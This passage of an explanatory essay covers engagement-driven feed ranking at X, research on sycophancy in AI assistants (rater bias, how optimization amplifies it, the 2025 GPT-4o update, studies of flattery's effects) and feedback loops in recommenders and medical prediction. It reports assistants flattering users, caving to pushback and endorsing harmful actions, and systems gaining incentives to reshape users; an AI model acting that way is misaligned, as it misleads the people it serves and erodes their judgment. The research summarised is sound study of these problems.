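Engagement still dominates ranking on the major platforms, according to Milli and colleagues, although many also use surveys. They cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies train models to predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. But few people answer surveys, so companies have far less data on stated preferences than on clicks.

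Much more detail is public about X. X says its current ranking model, Phoenix, is based on its Grok technology and predicts engagement with each post. The final score is still a weighted sum of these predictions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the code X released in 2026, counts about sixty predictions for each post, up from ten in April 2023. The weights include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for reporting the post.

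The weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, not to past actions, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A 10 per cent chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, as does a 1 per cent chance of a reply. A 1 in 5,000 chance that the viewer will report the post subtracts about 0.047. According to comments in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the ranking.

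X also gives extra weight to conversation between people who know each other, much as Facebook did in 2018. When the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20. The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and progressively reduces the scores of further posts by the same author. Posts with more negative than positive predictions go to the bottom.

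The weights have kept changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a release from around the end of November 2026, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

Mick also describes new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with the reply label. The public code doesn't include the final switch that turns this rule on, so outsiders can't confirm that it is active. If it is, it should reduce the reward for begging for replies, but a post that starts a quarrel without asking for replies could still earn points for them.

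## How can training on human approval produce flattery?

AI assistants often agree with users who are wrong, or approve of behaviour that deserves criticism. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution if the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Assistants that could correctly identify John Donne as the author of the poem "Song" would still analyse it as Sylvia Plath's if the user said she wrote it.

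Developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback itself.

### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features are equal. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72 per cent, so the 23 features were enough to predict people's choices almost as well as the larger model did.

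Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters would prefer an answer, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Some of that preference for agreement is reasonable, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. They then took how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one.

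| Dataset | Who chose | Lean towards agreement, all claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and in two of them the preference for supportive answers was much weaker for mistaken moral claims than for valid factual ones. The exception, Chatbot Arena, is worrying because its voters clearly preferred answers that supported people who were in the wrong about a moral question or a relationship.

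Whether raters like flattery therefore depends on who is rating and what they are rating. But even if raters reward agreement for good reasons, a reward model trained on their ratings could learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since they examined the ratings without training a model on them.

### How training magnifies a small lean

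Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in an assistant. They start with a finished reward model and analyze the effect of optimizing for it. As in the earlier example of raters who split 70–30, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is how hard the developer optimizes. Dividing by a number Z then makes the probabilities add up to 1. This training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but it never creates an answer that the starting model could not have given.

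Now let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of endorsement by

Cov(A, e^(s × r)) / Z

The covariance across the starting model's answers is positive if endorsing answers tend to have more weight than correcting ones. Sycophancy on a question therefore increases exactly when endorsing answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly.

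Suppose the starting model endorses some false belief 30 per cent of the time. Raters who see an endorsing answer next to a correcting one choose the endorsement 60 per cent of the time, whichever two answers they see. To reproduce those choices, a reward model has to score endorsement higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

If corrections score 0 and s is 1, each endorsing answer gets a weight of 1.5 and each correcting answer a weight of 1. Z is then 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of about 9 percentage points, so the trained assistant endorses the belief 39 per cent of the time. The second column of the table continues this example, and the other two columns each change one assumption.

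| Optimization strength s | Starts at 30%, raters choose endorsement 60% of the time | Starts at 1%, same raters | Starts at 30%, raters choose correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% | 0.7% |

At an optimization strength of 10, the assistant almost never corrects the user, even though the reward model is accurate and raters preferred the correction in two out of five comparisons. The third column shows that a starting model that rarely endorses the belief is much safer, at least until optimization becomes heavy. In the last column, the same process makes the assistant more truthful, so optimization is harmful only when raters usually prefer agreement to correction.

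Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, by generating N answers to each question and showing the user the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, the change in endorsement is

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If every endorsing answer scored just above every correcting one, the best of four answers would be a correction only when all four were corrections. The assistant would endorse the belief 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent of the time.

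### Which ratings produce the gap

In the example, every endorsing answer did equally well with raters. Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues look at averages. When optimization is light, the change in endorsement is approximately

s × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the starting rate of endorsement. They call the last term the mean reward gap. They prove that if raters' choices follow the rule used to fit the reward model, this gap is equal to the average log-odds that raters pick the endorsing answer over the correcting one.

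An average of log-odds can point in a different direction from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine-tenths of the endorsing answers are mild and win 60 per cent of the time, while the rest are so gushing that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Endorsement wins about 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.6) ≈ −0.09

On average, the reward model scores endorsement slightly lower than correction, so very light optimization makes the assistant a little less sycophantic. But by s = 1 the gushing answers have almost disappeared, the mild ones have become more common, and endorsement has risen from 30 to about 37 per cent. The reverse can also happen. Shapira and colleagues show a case where a few exceptionally good corrections prevail under heavy optimization. The mean reward gap therefore reliably predicts only the first effects of training.

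Raters' choices may also not follow the fitting rule exactly. In that case the mean reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where B is the raters' average log-odds, ε is the reward model's average error in predicting their choices between endorsing and correcting answers, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With the 60 per cent preference from the example and δ = 0.1, the gap must be positive as long as the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. A larger error doesn't make the gap disappear, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

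In this analysis, raters are biased towards the user's existing beliefs rather than a political side, so they would reward opposite answers for users with opposite views. A model can therefore still learn to agree with users from a dataset that covers both sides of an argument equally. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find a supportive answer kinder even when they know it is wrong, or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are common, ratings should be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, but Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

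### Tests on real reward models

The earlier finding that public reward models score agreement above correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of factual questions comes from a controlled test. Shapira and colleagues added user pressure, such as a tentative wrong guess, to each question. They then had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores of the two groups.

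Correction scored higher than agreement on most questions. The theory predicts that optimization should reduce sycophancy on those questions and increase it on the others, and the researchers observed this with best-of-N selection as N grew. They also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before it.

These reward models are small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones with private data. The researchers got the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to be accurate, so the supportive set may have scored well partly because it sounded more encouraging.

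Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Optimizing for it increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The reward model selected more truthful answers when the text it scored included a user's request for truthfulness. That fits the idea that both truth and agreement earn reward, in a balance that varies from question to question.

Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges, which might not share the raters' biases. The Meta study gives some reason for caution. The researchers picked 20 admirable values that they thought were likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write grading guidelines for them. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, yet the guideline for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections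 even when the user is factually wrong".

For each guideline, the team then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that followed the guideline and another with a judge that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases and the second in 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for models trained with a judge that had no such guideline. The gap between the first two groups is small, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 and appeared for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others, so the problem depends on how a guideline describes a value.

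### Does sycophancy begin with RLHF?

Developers build an assistant in stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and a later stage trains it on people's preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five open families at these stages.

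Researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability the model gave each option. This let them separate how far the suggestion moved the model from how firmly it held its original answer. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 3 units of log-odds and the suggestion shifts it by 2 towards a wrong one. It keeps its answer, while a model with a lead of only 1 would switch. Training after the base stage made these leads about two to twenty times larger, so the finished models switched less often than the base models even though the suggestion moved them just as much. Someone who counted only changed answers would have concluded that training had made the models more independent.

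Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Across ten such comparisons between sources, all the model families and four sets of questions, the finished models favored the same source as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this hardly counts as deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" recommends nothing but had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

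When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, however, base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely and, depending on the model, between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. When the user's second message named a wrong alternative, the models trained beyond the base stage switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly.

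This evidence suggests that later training causes the habit of giving in, but it doesn't show that RLHF in particular is responsible. The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the habit in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 the habit increased at every stage. The example answers used in fine-tuning might favour deference, but the study can't show which component is responsible.

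The results are compatible with the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, who take a tendency as given and explain when optimization amplifies it. Yao and colleagues studied mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked only at the answer letter each model chose. They didn't measure praise or moral approval, where raters' tastes may well matter more than on exam questions.

### The GPT-4o update

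The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI explained it a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight on each signal shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

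Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' concerns and launched the model.

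The update reached all users on 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

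The A/B test missed the problem. It measured users' immediate approval, as the new reward signal did, so a model trained to win approval could be expected to do well. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on that approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

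The episode fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, gave no figures, and did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the effects of the other changes.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that eight months later some users were still campaigning under the name Keep4o to bring it back. In October one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people could run it.

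Software developers kept access to the model for longer. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version for removal on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date developers lose all access to GPT-4o.

The campaigners were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before. The October proposal praised how well GPT-4o followed jokes, tone of voice and movement in a live video conversation. The campaigners' loyalty is therefore poor evidence that people want flattery, but it does complicate OpenAI's first explanation. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, yet people who still miss a model after eight months would presumably score highly on that measure too. A high score doesn't show whether people enjoy a model's company, depend on it or both.

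### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often AI assistants approve of what users do and how that approval affects users (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Among the answers that clearly took a side, they calculated the share in which each model endorsed the user's action.

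On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, while the models endorsed it about 87 per cent of the time on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, understates this difference if read as a ratio.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

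Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference the approving version made.

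| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

A more neutral tone did not protect people, nor did knowing that an AI had written the reply. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. One likely reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

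Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Some described it as objective or fair, and in the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. If a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings from people like these, it will reward the kind of answers that made the participants less willing to apologize.

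The experiments have important limits. They compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The study also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not what they later did.

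*Science* published a letter about the study in July. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that training on users' preferences will predictably produce sycophancy, but questions the comparison with humans. Reddit commenters are strangers with nothing to lose by being blunt, whereas people often flatter those they know. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the letter's further point that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and less useful.

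In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defend the comparison with strangers by arguing that many users expect an impartial opinion, and they report similar results with paid crowdworkers in place of Reddit users. We don't yet know whether friends would flatter as much as the models do. The choice of baseline matters less for the three experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply and so didn't depend on how often humans flatter.

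### How sycophantic are recent models?

In the Meta study, dated October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 invented messages that tempt an assistant to agree when it shouldn't. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When given only the message, the best model agreed inappropriately 0.18 per cent of the time and the worst 47.88 per cent. At least one company has nearly eliminated sycophancy on this test, which shows that current training methods don't inevitably produce it.

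The models gave in most often to users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement, so they may be least likely to correct the people who most need it. On average, they gave in 34.2 per cent of the time when the user's message signalled little openness to disagreement, and 14.0 per cent when it signalled a lot.

Many assistants now remember facts about their users, and the study also tested how this memory affects agreement. The researchers placed different material before each message, including a one-paragraph profile of the user and long earlier conversations.

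| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.5 |

The profile increased agreement in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to what they were told about the user. OpenAI had reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

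The users in this test were synthetic, and the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary conversations. The test doesn't cover the GPT-6 generation, which came out too late. Its results can't be compared directly with those of Cheng and colleagues, because this test counts failures to challenge a doubtful claim, while theirs counts explicit approval of what a user did.

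## What changes when a recommender shapes the behaviour it learns from?

A recommender decides what people see, and their reactions become the data for its next version. The party guest model leaves out this feedback loop because it assumes users don't change. Lerman lists the loop as one of the three causes of functional misalignment, and it could explain why better prediction might make the problem worse.

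### A toy loop

In a hypothetical case, a user clicks on 52 per cent of the cookery posts she sees and 50 per cent of the football posts. The system always shows the topic with the higher click rate. Each round, the rate for the topic shown moves a tenth of the way towards 100 per cent as she gets used to it, and the rate for the other topic falls by a tenth of its value. Before each round, the operator retrains a model that predicts the latest measured rate.

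| After round | Cookery | Football | Error in predicting the cookery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.9 points |

The predictions are good from the start and keep improving, and the user clicks far more than she did at first. If the operator shows her football after round 10, she mostly ignores it, which seems to confirm that the model was right about her.

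Yet she barely preferred cookery when the loop began. If the starting rates had been reversed, she would have ended up with football at 0.83. The initial gap might even have been measurement noise. If the operator had shown each topic 1,000 times, two equally popular topics would differ by at least two percentage points more than a third of the time.

The example doesn't show that she is worse off, since she may have found a hobby she enjoys. It also assumes a strong feedback loop, but real users get bored, which counteracts it.

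### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with settings θ is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a data point Z, and E means the average, there are two ways to define a good model:

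θ_best = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

A stable model beats the alternatives on the data it has already produced, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. To find the best model, a developer would have to test each model on the data it would itself produce and compare the results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model produces cannot be used to show that another model would be better.

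Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a feed. Suppose that without the system's influence, keen users would click 60 per cent of the time and reluctant users 40 per cent. Each point a prediction is above or below 50 moves the actual click rate 0.3 points in the same direction. The model first predicts 60 per cent for keen users, but they click 63 per cent of the time. After retraining, it predicts 63 per cent and they click 63.9 per cent of the time. With further retraining, the prediction settles at about 64.3 per cent, where it matches the actual click rate.

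That model is stable, but it isn't the best, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error. The best model predicts 75 per cent for keen users, who then click 67.5 per cent of the time. Its prediction is 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error on individual clicks is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions push users closer to always or never clicking, which makes their clicks easier to predict. Neither formula measures whether users are better off.

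Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes to the model have only small effects on behaviour. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and gives an example where the usual methods for finding stable models lead to the largest error instead of the smallest.

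The toy loop has two stable end points, one where the user clicks only on cookery and one where she clicks only on football. The model would predict perfectly at either, so neither formula favours one over the other.

This resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. One difference is that Goodhart's law describes a statistical relationship that breaks down, while a self-fulfilling prediction can strengthen the relationship between forecast and outcome. In that case, an operator watching for a breakdown will see nothing wrong.

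### How accuracy can hide harm

Medicine has the clearest examples, because there is less doubt about which outcomes are bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

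In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. A common measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.60 when everyone gets radiotherapy and rises to 0.71 under the new policy, because the deaths the policy causes are among patients the model had already ranked lower.

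Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the AUC is a good or bad sign. They assume two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |
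| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes a common kind of success. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, those people have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from everyone else. The model's AUC then falls, and a hospital that judged the model by AUC might withdraw a policy that was saving lives.

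Another test is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with what happens. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail it, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have changed any patient group's outcomes. A model that was calibrated beforehand and then improved outcomes would therefore fail too, so failure doesn't show whether patients are doing better or worse.

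The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. Here the retrained model would correctly predict 20 per cent survival, and the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit from it. The model would be stable and pass both tests.

The hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to identify patients with a poor outlook and spare them treatment that doctors expect to be futile. This doesn't show that the scores cause harm, but any harm may be hard to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If the technology improved enough to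 save some of them, a hospital that kept to the rule wouldn't find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such predictions impede learning even when they don't change the outcome, as when a patient would have died with or without the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not others, then comparing how the two groups' patients do. The equivalent for a feed is an A/B test that measures something other than clicks or prediction error.

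### One audience, eight different hits

In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested what happens when people can see what is already popular (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). They built MusicLab, a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs.

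Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting from zero. Differences between the worlds therefore couldn't come from the songs or the kind of people in each world.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among visitors who chose without seeing the download counts. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which replaced the randomly arranged grid of songs with a very simple recommender, a list ordered by downloads.

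In the MusicLab experiment, Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts. They found that better songs did better on average when visitors could see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Lerman uses MusicLab as an example of functional misalignment and writes that quality poorly predicted popularity, which is a stronger claim than the original result supports.

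In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), 12,207 people used a version of the market in which the researchers had inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Clicks kept rising in the toy loop, but here people downloaded fewer songs overall, which would have given an operator who counted downloads a reason to worry.

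These experiments show that earlier choices can make the same choices more likely later, but they don't show that tastes change. Each person could take part only once, and may have used the counts only to decide what to try first. The site also had no model that learned about individual users.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the field experiment mentioned earlier, which followed the same people for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American X users to use either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and assigned the feeds at random. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

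Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure what happens when people start using the algorithm and when they stop. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
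|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, which is a small effect, and raised engagement by 0.14 SD.

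A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization didn't change. The estimates were within 0.004 SD of zero and precise enough that the study probably didn't miss a large effect. People came to see some issues differently without changing party or disliking the other side more. Polarization can shift in a short time, though. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which researchers changed it by moving posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed.

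The results were probably lopsided because people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more likely to appear, liberal posts 3 per cent more likely, and posts from news organizations 58 per cent less likely. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

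This could explain why researchers found no political effects when they turned off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Their participants had already been using ranked feeds, perhaps for years, and turning the ranking off can't measure the effects it had already had on them.

But the comparison has a weakness, which is that it involves different people rather than the same people with the algorithm switched on and then off. Those who switched it on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, while most of the others had probably just kept the default. The groups differed in age and education, and although adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, they may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see.

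The political direction may also be specific to X in 2023, and the effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University, Costa asks what several years of exposure might do. Seven weeks of data can't show whether the effect would keep growing or level off.

The study shows that a feed can change whom people follow and what they think, but not how X's models then learned from those changes.

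### When a system gains a reason to change its users

The system in the toy loop shows whatever has the higher click rate now, and the change in the user is a side effect. Suppose instead that the system also counts future clicks, and that football is more habit-forming, so that its click rate moves a fifth of the way to 1 each time it is shown, rather than a tenth. A system that maximizes clicks in the next round only still shows cookery, at 0.52 against 0.50. Over two rounds, football earns slightly more clicks, 1.10 against 1.09, and over ten rounds it earns 7.8 against 6.9. A system that maximizes clicks over more than one round will therefore choose football, because showing it makes the user more likely to click on it later.

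A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, for example by driving away people whose tastes are hard to guess. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study when training makes a system act on the incentive to cause such changes. They say an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if training would lead the system to learn the behaviour, and hidden if it wouldn't.

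Developers often hide the incentive by training a system to consider only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to test whether this works. In each round, a program can "defect", which adds half a point to its score in that round but takes a full point off in the next. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and programs trained with basic methods nearly always did.

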